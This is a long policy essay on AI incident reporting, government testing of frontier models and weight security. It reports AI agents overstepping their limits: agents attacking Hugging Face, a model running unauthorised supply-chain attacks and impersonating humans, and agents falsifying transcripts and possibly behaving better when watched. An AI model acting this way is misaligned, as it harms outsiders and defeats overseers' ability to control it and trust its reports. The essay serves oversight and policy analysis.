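Other reporting rules would cover more of the events that the state laws leave out. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but it defines these as incidents that have already caused serious harm. The EU's code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, which companies that sign the code must report within five days.

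*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a more flexible definition of an incident. Before releasing a frontier system, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable danger. An incident would then be any event that weakens a claim in that argument. If the company had claimed that its model could not help a non-expert carry out a cyberattack, evidence that it had nearly done so would count, even if no damage resulted. The company would have 24 hours to notify a government agency, which could examine the model and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

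Ortega's definition includes near misses without anyone having to list them in advance, but what it covers depends on how much the company claims. Few events can contradict a handful of vague claims, so companies have an incentive to be vague, as they do with safety frameworks under the disclosure laws. The proposal also covers only systems that companies have released to the public, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Ortega acknowledges that companies could write safety cases for internal use too, and after July 2026 those seem more urgent than cases for public systems.

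The US government chose a definition aimed at agents like OpenAI's. On 16 October 2026 the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the operator's controls. A "near-miss" is an event that fell short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Under the practices, companies should share information about both with NIST's testing centre, CAISSI, and with the NSA, after meeting any legal duties.

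| | State laws | EU AI Act and code | Ortega's proposal | October 2026 practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Serious harm and, under the code, serious cyber breaches | Any event that weakens the company's national security case | Significant uninstructed actions that compromise controls |
| Near misses | Only deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | Mostly excluded | Included | Included |
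| Deadline | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | 2 to 15 days under the code | 24 hours | None |
| Mandatory | Yes | The Act is, and the code binds companies that sign it | Yes, if enacted | No |

The OpenAI case gives some idea of how much these differences matter. If the events that staff saw around 26 May had counted as an incident, a report under California's deadline would have arrived by about 10 June, a month before the attack. If only the alert of 27 June had counted, the same deadline would have fallen on 12 July, when the attack was already under way. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June and Ortega's 24-hour deadline on 28 June. Even a slow deadline would have been useful under a wide definition of an incident, but under a narrower one, the length of the deadline could have decided whether the report came in time.

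It is much less clear that officials would have acted on a report. OpenAI's staff had the facts on 27 June and let the evaluation continue. A state emergency office would have had to spot, from a brief summary, a danger that OpenAI's experts had missed, and California's law gives its office no power to halt a test. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have investigators and the authority to demand details. They also want states to share what they learn with the federal government, which has more expertise in national security. Some state laws currently restrict such sharing of companies' assessments of internal use.

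A wide definition could also produce too many reports. METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests, and a single OpenAI evaluation launched tens of thousands of agents. If every attempt counted, an agency might receive thousands of reports a month and read almost none. Companies could report escapes and attacks at once, and log minor events for a regular summary. Arnold and Llerena suggest something similar, and would let companies combine and anonymise reports so that those that look hardest for problems aren't punished for finding them.

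The October practices are voluntary, which avoids new legal burdens, but companies with the most embarrassing incidents have the most reason to ignore them. *National Law Review* expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably, so insurers and courts may eventually give companies some reason to follow them. The practices are also aimed at the companies running the agents, and the Mitiga executive points out that none of the known victims was training or evaluating such an agent when it was hit. The practices ask developers to notify the organisations their agents have harmed, but offer those organisations little guidance.

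### What other industries have learned about reporting

People fail to report many incidents even when the rules are clear. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, a 2012 report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, used hospital records to show that staff had reported only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients, often because they didn't think they were required to. Reporting of drug side effects may be worse. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that, in the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported.

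Reporting rates are much higher in some areas of aviation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration. In the invented example, developers noticed 50% of precursors and reported 80% of those that qualified, so 40% of qualifying precursors were reported. With the wide definition, that produced 8 reports a year. The hospitals' 14% rate would produce about 3, and the wildlife-strike rate about 18.

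AI incidents are probably more like the hospital cases. A bird strike often leaves physical evidence and is rarely anyone's fault, whereas an AI agent that quietly exceeded its instructions may leave only a few lines in a very long log, and reporting it may embarrass whoever set it up. The aviation system's use of many sources would be easy to copy, however. The FAA gets reports from at least ten sources besides its main one, and runs eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. In AI, too, outsiders sometimes know about an incident first, as Hugging Face did. California's reporting channel is open to members of the public, who could use it to report an attack by an agent before its developer notices the agent is missing.

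Wei and Heim also found that few reporting systems succeed at both learning from mistakes and punishing them, because people who expect a fine keep quiet. Pilots can report their own errors in confidence to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and the FAA usually waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days. OpenAI had no such protection. After it voluntarily disclosed the breach, several state attorneys general told it to preserve documents, and Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had sent a subpoena. Another company might conclude that OpenAI should have disclosed less.

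There is also a good case for penalties, since a company that repeatedly ignores warnings and then harms a stranger shouldn't escape them by reporting the harm. Wei and Heim suggest running separate systems for the two purposes. For AI, this could mean a confidential channel for near misses and a mandatory channel for incidents that harm outsiders, with fines for concealing them.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission not only collects reports but also estimates how close each event came to damaging a reactor's core, through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. As a simplified example, suppose core damage requires three independent safeguards to fail, and each fails one time in 100 when needed. If two fail on the same day, the chance of core damage that day is one in 100, even if the third works and the reactor is unharmed. The programme counts an event as a precursor if this probability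 is at least one in a million. The estimates let analysts rank events that all ended without an accident.

Nobody can do this calculation for AI yet, because there is no agreed list of safeguards and nobody knows how often each one fails or whether one clever agent could defeat several together. This helps explain why "materially increased catastrophic risk" is a difficult legal test. A simpler record of which safeguards failed and what stopped the agent would still help officials compare events. For the Hugging Face attack, the record would show that none of OpenAI's safeguards stopped the agents before they reached another company's systems.

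People in the nuclear industry also understood one precursor but didn't act on it in time. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling water but recovered. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to send new instructions to operators at similar plants. Those instructions had not gone out by March 1979, when a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators made much the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

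### Systems that behave well when watched

Incident reports can reveal misalignment only when a system does something that people can see. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and some noted that the attack was outside their task before joining in. A developer would have nothing to report if its system behaved well whenever misbehavior was likely to be caught.

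Suppose instead that 10 of the 40 precursors in the invented example involve a model concealing what it is doing, and that developers notice 5% of those and 65% of the other 30. They would still notice half overall, and with the wide definition the government would still receive 8 reports a year. But only one report every five years would concern concealment, so officials would learn almost nothing about the cases that should worry them most.

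A fall in the number of reports would be just as hard to interpret. If a developer penalises every visible escape during training, its models may stop trying to escape or may learn to avoid detection, and the number of reports would fall either way. To address this, the October practices call for companies to recover from an incident in training without reinforcing the behaviour that caused it or making later misbehaviour harder to detect. They also call for keeping agents away from the monitoring logs and having key facts checked by people and by models from a different family. These measures should increase the share of concealed events that are noticed, though nobody knows by how much.

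One of the METR and Redwood investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, described the Hugging Face incident as a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That may be too pessimistic, because models are unlikely to become good at concealment all at once, and the falsified transcripts at OpenAI were easy to spot. Clumsy attempts like these are some of the most valuable things a company could report, because they warn everyone else that transcripts may soon become less trustworthy. But the period in which attempts are this easy to spot could be short, and a reporting system that takes several years to set up might miss it.

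### Using the same channel for misuse and accidents

People who doubt that AI systems will turn against their developers can still want an incident reporting channel, since it also covers misuse and accidents. Often nobody can tell misalignment, misuse and accidents apart at first. When Hugging Face discovered the attack, it could have been dealing with criminals using an AI agent. Anthropic blamed the breaches by its own models mainly on operational mistakes. Because of a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, the test machines had live internet access, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. By that account, the breaches look more like accidents than misalignment, even though the victims would have seen much the same thing as Hugging Face did.

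It therefore makes sense to collect reports by what happened, such as unauthorised access to an outside system, and to work out the cause afterwards. The October practices don't quite do this, because they treat an action as instructed, and so not a control incident, if an attacker tricked the agent with hidden instructions or planted a back door in the model. This keeps the category useful for studying misalignment, but a company may not know for weeks whether its agent was tricked. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans for broader guidance that might fill the gap, with one part covering cyberattacks involving AI systems and another possibly covering misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

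For misuse, the most useful reports would probably concern failed attempts. A developer that catches someone trying to get help with a pathogen could warn other developers before the person tries their models. For accidents, incident reporting would work much as it does in aviation, where one operator's mistake can lead the rest to check their equipment. Reporting offers much less protection against power concentration. If a chief executive or a head of government directs agents against political opponents, the agents are following their operator's instructions, and the people who would have to file the report work for the person responsible.

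## Government testing of advanced models

An agency can use an incident report only if its staff understand the kind of system involved, and they learn most by testing such systems themselves. To do this, a government needs specialists, most of whom could earn more at an AI company, and secure computers that can contain a dangerous model while they run it. It also needs access to new models before release, tests that measure something useful, and a way to get findings to someone who can act on them. If any of these is missing, the rest may achieve little. For instance, even a skilled team will be testing last year's models if it lacks access to new ones.

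### From an access agreement to a published result

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US government's testing centre evaluated ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI had signed voluntary agreements with the centre and its British counterpart. Under the American agreement, the centre's staff got early access to the product and used it to learn how the system was built. They later attacked the released version and found two security flaws that nobody had reported before.

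At first the testers thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then got around those protections by combining the flaws with a method of hijacking AI agents, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI's account, published in September 2025, says the collaboration provided "rapid feedback loops" for resolving such problems.

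The team needed expertise in both cybersecurity and AI agents, since specialists in only one might have concluded that the flaws were harmless and looked no further. The shared goals of OpenAI and the government also helped. A company has strong reason to fix a flaw that lets criminals impersonate its customers. It would have much less reason to cooperate if the testers concluded that its product was too dangerous to sell, and a voluntary agreement would not require it to act on their findings.

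### What the UK institute found in 2026

The British government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. Its most striking results of 2026 concern what models can do to computer networks and the actions they take without being asked.

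Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, AISI tested in a simulation whether the model would stay within the limits of a security exercise. The filters that normally block cyberattacks were off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews.

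AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human contractor might also have claimed that such a poor reply gave permission, but few would have taken it as permission to deceive strangers and sabotage their software.

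AISI had already seen agents do something similar to real people. In a cyber evaluation from 25 to 28 July, it gave agents access to the live internet because a real attacker would have it. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet across 122 attempts at two challenges, according to a passage of its technical report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that an agent targeted real people and organisations in 10 runs, or about 8%. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest.

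In the most serious case, The Indian Express reported, an agent used false identities to pose as a human while seeking approval to run malicious code it had written. The attempts failed and AISI knows of no harm, but it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered its test design. AISI was able to resume most of its evaluations by 1 October.

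The July incident qualifies the claim that testing is a no-regret measure. A tester who removes a capable model's safeguards and connects it to the internet can cause the harm that the test was meant to help prevent. For misalignment risk, testing is better than inaction only if the testers can contain the models, so the cost of testing includes securing the laboratory.

### A simulated attack on a company

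Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network test so far, simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has no deliberately planted way in, and its defences are stronger than those of The Last Ones, the simulated network on which AISI tested a Claude model in April. AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the work took five months and that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

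On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. The agents began with a connection to the network but no login details. Their only objective was to gain administrative control of the research systems, and they received no advice on how to do it. The run counts below come from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

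| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in completed runs | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

Twelve runs is a small sample, so the true success rate could be well below 100%. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve. Even that lower rate would be a serious risk to the company being attacked.

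The test conditions are a better reason for caution. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the simulated company had automated protection but no security team to detect and respond to intruders. Some Windows protections were off because they didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The result is therefore better evidence of what an attacker could do from inside a network than of how easily one could get in. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

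AISI believes the models can probably do more than it measured. Haigh also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He advised organisations to repair known weaknesses within hours, not days, and to disconnect old systems they can't monitor. This advice wasn't new, and it would be worth following against human attackers too.

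### Which fears the tests address

Zero Energy is mainly a test for misuse, because it shows what a criminal or hostile state might do with a model without working safeguards. AISI has also measured how long it takes for comparable abilities to appear in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. On cyber tasks, two recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an open-weight model with GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability should appear between January and April 2027. People who worry about AI races can also use the gap to judge how far competitors are behind the leading companies, though it excludes whatever those companies have not released.

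Hacking ability is also relevant to misalignment, since a system would need it to escape its developer's control. But ability alone is poor evidence of how a system will behave. The supply-chain simulation and the live-internet runs are more useful because nobody had asked for the attacks. The live-internet runs are also relevant to accidents, because AISI chose to allow internet access, which let a misbehaving agent reach strangers.

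Ordinary accidents get less attention. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, said in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even for tasks as simple as booking a flight. An evaluator who checks only whether the agent booked the right flight could miss a serious mistake it made while booking it.

Hardly anyone in government tests for power concentration. When Britain renamed its AI institute in February 2025, the science and technology department's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the risks the institute would study. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, added threats to human control in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the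 Munich Security Conference*. Neither list includes power concentration.

The gap is partly technical. Evaluators give a model tasks and record what it does, but power concentration depends on who gives the orders, who else can see them, and whether a court or a board can stop them. Evaluators could still check whether a model refuses to help an official defy a court, or whether it has a hidden loyalty to its developer's executives. But they would need access to the version that insiders use, and a government laboratory may be reluctant to investigate how its own ministers might abuse the model.

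### The American centre

The US counterpart of AISI, part of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November 2026 AP described it as a tiny division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

CAISSI receives $10 million a year. Assuming a specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, which may be low, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. AP puts the budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, which implies roughly $80 million for the British institute. The US economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, so Britain spends roughly 60 times as much on its centre as a share of national income. Both ratios cover only these two offices, not all government spending on testing. The NSA now also has a role in assessing AI models, and the $10 million excludes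 its spending on that work.

The centre has lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House asked the first, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started, and some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, is now also its acting director.

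In June, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented a new executive order. Publication had not resumed by November. The centre was still testing models internally in June, so officials may have learned a good deal that they haven't shared. But outside researchers and companies that want to know whether a product is safe to buy can't check unpublished results.

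Two former officials also told AP anonymously that the centre's staff had recently begun sending informal reports to the White House, at the administration's request. Some critics fear that political appointees could alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

Britain's experience suggests that closeness to political leaders can be useful. In August 2025 the prime minister made AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, his AI adviser, and she split her time between the two jobs, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). In November 2026 AISI's directors wrote to a later prime minister, Andy Burnham, to warn him about growing risks, and he asked them to publish the letter. CAISSI's problem is that the White House can stop it from publishing,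 and has apparently chosen to do so.

Some of its work still reaches the public through a partner. The company Scale AI developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous applications, under a February 2025 research agreement with the centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the government chose chemistry as the subject. Scale has kept the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them.

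Scale tested roughly 30 advanced models. They answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous. The researchers had expected refusals to become more common as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but they found no such pattern.

This is useful evidence about safeguards against misuse, but weaker evidence about how many people could make a chemical weapon, because a novice with a correct answer still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Scale also sells testing services and wants to build similar tests in other fields, so the government needs enough expertise of its own to judge what it is buying.

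### A classified test of hacking ability

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It called for a voluntary framework for testing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks, and officials completed the framework by early August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The government can invite companies to take part but can't compel them.

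The order gives most of the work to national security agencies, which develop classified benchmarks for hacking ability. A model that reaches the secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". If its developer has agreed to participate, the government asks for access for up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The partners get the model before everyone else, presumably so they can find and fix their weaknesses.

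There are decent reasons for secrecy. A published benchmark could show attackers which abilities matter most, and developers could train their models to score well on it. But secrecy also keeps the public from knowing whether the threshold is sensible, or whether officials apply it equally to a friendly company and one the president dislikes. The framework also covers only hacking, so a model that was excellent at biology or at deceiving its overseers could pass easily.

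The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards, while government agencies keep the final decision. It also proposes that NIST consult the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, then publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

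Both changes seem worthwhile. The research centres already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. But they do depend on the Defense Department, so they are better placed to catch the NSA's technical mistakes than to resist political pressure. Public criteria for trusted partners would help address worries about power concentration, because a government could otherwise hand out early access to a powerful hacking tool as a valuable favour.

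Some people would prefer less testing of any kind. The investor David Sacks, then a White House adviser, warned that an overzealous process could slow the release of new models. A 30-day wait is short in most industries, but it may seem long to companies in a close race. Because the framework is voluntary, the companies that object most can decline to take part.

### When a model recognises the test

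AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its GPT-6 Astra results. The model may have noticed signs that its surroundings were artificial and changed its behavior, which could make the results too alarming or not alarming enough.

Suppose Astra recognised the simulation in half the runs. If it never attacked in those runs, it attacked in about 58% of the runs where it mistook the targets for real ones. If it attacked only in the runs it recognised as simulated, its attack rate against targets it mistook for real was zero. The observed overall rate of 29.2% is compatible with both possibilities, and testers can't find out which is right simply by asking the model.

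In the July runs, other agents made similar attempts against real people, which makes the harmless explanation less convincing. AISI is unsure, though, how far those agents understood that the people were real. After reviewing transcripts and earlier incidents, it concluded that Astra might attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

AISI also found information from past incidents valuable for assessing the model. Incident reporting and testing therefore support each other, since a report from one company can help evaluators know what to look for in another company's model. This works less well for failures that have never happened, and AISI calls finding those an urgent and unsolved problem.

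### Access that a company can withdraw

AISI has no legal power to make companies hand over their models. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* cites a September 2026 Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* adds that, according to AISI, Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The White House had also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until a US review was complete.

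In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. AISI's December results included OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The worst fears about lost access did not come true in 2026, but Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain has a much larger testing budget than the United States, but its access depends on American companies and perhaps on the American president.

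Parliament could require access as a condition of selling a model in Britain. Companies might then release their models there later, or not at all. A legal right to access finished models would also not cover those that a company used only internally. Private evaluators also depend on companies for access, and companies can limit what they see or stop using them. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an OpenAI employee criticised Anthropic, a competitor, for heavily redacting the public version of a METR study of its research.

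### Findings that nobody has to act on

AISI shares its findings with developers, who decide what to change. Unlike a medicines regulator, it doesn't approve or ban products. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with safeguards designed to block the behaviour AISI had found, which was a reasonable response if the safeguards work. AISI suggested that isolation and monitoring might also be needed, and that these could become less reliable as models improve.

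The November letter to Burnham shows how a receptive government can respond to a finding. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes AISI as telling him that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham repeated the warning to a parliamentary committee. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency.

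That is a fast response for a government. But the summit where leaders might sign the agreement is in November 2027, and nothing Burnham announced lets a British official stop a dangerous release before then. Someone who fears misalignment could reasonably say that AISI has done its job but the rest of the state still has no assigned role.

### Why supporters want the team anyway

Supporters of public testing, including Winter and Bullock, reply that a team of experienced evaluators takes years to build. AISI's record partly supports this. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with drawing leading technical specialists into government despite paying less than the private sector. It had been doing so for almost three years before the incidents of July 2026 made the need obvious.

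Zero Energy shows that preparing a test is a bigger obstacle for governments than paying to run it. Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost come to about $2,000, which almost any government could afford, but specialists took five months to build the network. An agency with a suitable test ready could use it within the 30 days that the US framework allows, whereas one starting from nothing would still be designing the test when the company released the model.

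Governments need lasting teams that can build new tests, because a test may be out of date within months, as Zero Energy nearly was when it was released. Britain spends roughly $80 million a year on its team, a modest price even if the most worrying predictions about AI turn out to be wrong. The United States spends less, but a specialist deciding whether to join its centre has to consider that one director lasted days and another a few months.

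## Securing model weights against theft

Unlike the other measures usually proposed as no-regret, protecting model weights can prevent harm without anyone having to act on new information. But the strongest protection could cost tens of billions of dollars and slow research, and the public may be able to download an equally capable model within months.

### What a thief gains

A developer that sells access to a model keeps the weights on computers it controls, so it can block dangerous requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without any of these safeguards.

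The thief also avoids the cost of training, which is nearly all the expense. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), so a thief with $1,000 could have generated at least 200 million tokens, or roughly 150 million words.

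Nobody can undo a theft once copies have spread. RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Criminals would want a stolen model mainly because it lacks safeguards, while a rival state would also save the time and money needed to train its own.

### RAND's five levels

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, most of them from AI companies, the security industry and government. They then defined five security levels based on the kind of attacker each should stop.

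| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, and outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access, and software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
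| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolation from all outside networks, and eight independent layers of security |

The top two levels differ mainly in how much priority the attacker gives the target. Each of the leading states can run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop, but gives top priority to only a handful.

The hardware limit at SL4 is useful because a frontier model is far larger than anything it writes. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the hardware limits output to 100 kilobytes a second. The system could still send out dozens of pages of text every second, but copying the weights would take about 230 days. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work. Others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm that work.

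The experts broadly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at each higher level. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a limit in the low tens. The requirements for SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed guesses about what would work.

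### What developers say they meet

RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" in 2024. The Institute for Security and Technology runs the SL5 Task Force, which is trying to make that level achievable. The institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that best practice at AI companies still falls short of SL5. The institute expects that, on the current path, AI systems will probably automate AI research before SL5 is achievable. Some practices were much weaker. Lisa Thiergart, the Task Force's senior director, said in a 2025 talk, *Security*, that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, which RAND's benchmark rules out from SL2 upwards.

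Public commitments were also modest in 2025, when Nevo reviewed them in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that substantially increased someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies may have strengthened their plans since.

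Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stricter protections for model weights that the company introduced in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, says the company hopes and expects to keep its models highly protected against "most attackers" but can't guarantee it, which doesn't rule out theft by a capable state.

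Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends roughly SL4 for the whole industry once AI can automate the work of large research teams, but the company does not commit to reaching that level alone. It thinks its systems could plausibly do such work as soon as early 2027. It aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027, so it could have such systems before those improvements are in place.

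### What the highest level would cost

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft written for the Task Force, is the most detailed plan for SL5. The plan is designed to withstand an attacker with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. A company would train and use its best models on a network with no outside connections. It would keep the weights in "enclaves", each inside a single building, and only the most thoroughly vetted staff could enter without an escort.

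Nevo puts the cost of building full-scale SL5 facilities at "tens of billions" of dollars. $20 billion would fund the US government's testing centre for 2,000 years at its current budget. But Nevo's figure covers entire data centres, some of which companies might have built anyway, so the extra cost of security is presumably lower.

Slower research could matter more to companies. Staff would have to carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted disks, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training one model across several sites might become infeasible. One speculative workaround is to carry updates between the sites once a day.

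Anthropic said in May 2026 that it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, but it reported no figure. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments in the near future.

SL5 also suits some uses of AI much better than others. A company can't keep a model off the internet while selling online access to it. RAND called for more research on this problem, and the Task Force's draft mainly addresses companies whose AI systems do research internally. The public might therefore never get to use the best-protected models.

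Outside researchers would find those models harder to study. Interpretability research, which examines how a model works internally, requires direct access to the weights. Under the draft, researchers would have to do this work inside an enclave, where nobody can run a program until it has been tested and approved. A visiting researcher who normally revises a program ten times a day would need ten approvals a day. Evaluators who only ask the model questions would lose less, but they would probably have to travel to a secure site.

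The Task Force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, starting in 2028 or 2029, rather than take on all these burdens now. They would begin early on the things that take years, such as constructing suitable buildings and persuading chipmakers to add security features. The plan is an option-preserving measure, because if nobody ever needed SL5, companies would have wasted the preparation but avoided years of slower research.

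### Protecting a lead

People who worry about AI races want weight security because a developer with a lead has time to be careful. If the leader is four months ahead, it can spend three of them testing and fixing a dangerous model and still release it first. If a rival steals the model, the leader loses that time. But strict security also slows the leader down, which uses up some of the lead.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer starts the year four months ahead and has a 40% chance of a theft that wipes out its lead. Its expected lead at the end of the year is 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 months. Strong security cuts the chance of theft to 10% but slows research by 10%, which costs 1.2 months over the year. The expected lead is then (4 − 1.2) × 0.9 = 2.5 months, hardly better than before. If security slows research by 20%, the expected lead falls to 1.4 months. The break-even point is a slowdown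 of about 11%, so the productivity cost that Anthropic is trying to measure could decide whether strong security preserves a lead at all. (If competitors had to follow the same rules, they would slow down too, but a foreign competitor probably wouldn't have to.)

Even a company that keeps its lead might use the time to get further ahead rather than to be more cautious, and rivals who can't see what it is doing may assume the worst and hurry. Thiergart and colleagues note that states have strong incentives either to acquire AI that can automate research or to prevent rivals from having it. A state that gives up on stealing a model might therefore try to sabotage it. Anthropic's policy suggests that developers bound by the same credible safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights, which could ease this problem. Without an arrangement like this, I would not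 expect security to make a race much safer.

A rival can also catch up without the weights by learning the methods and know-how that developers use to improve their models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) examines these insights. They are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and an employee can give some of them away in a brief conversation. The rival would still need computers, data and months of training, so securing the weights delays the rival even if the ideas leak.

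### Keeping a misaligned system in one place

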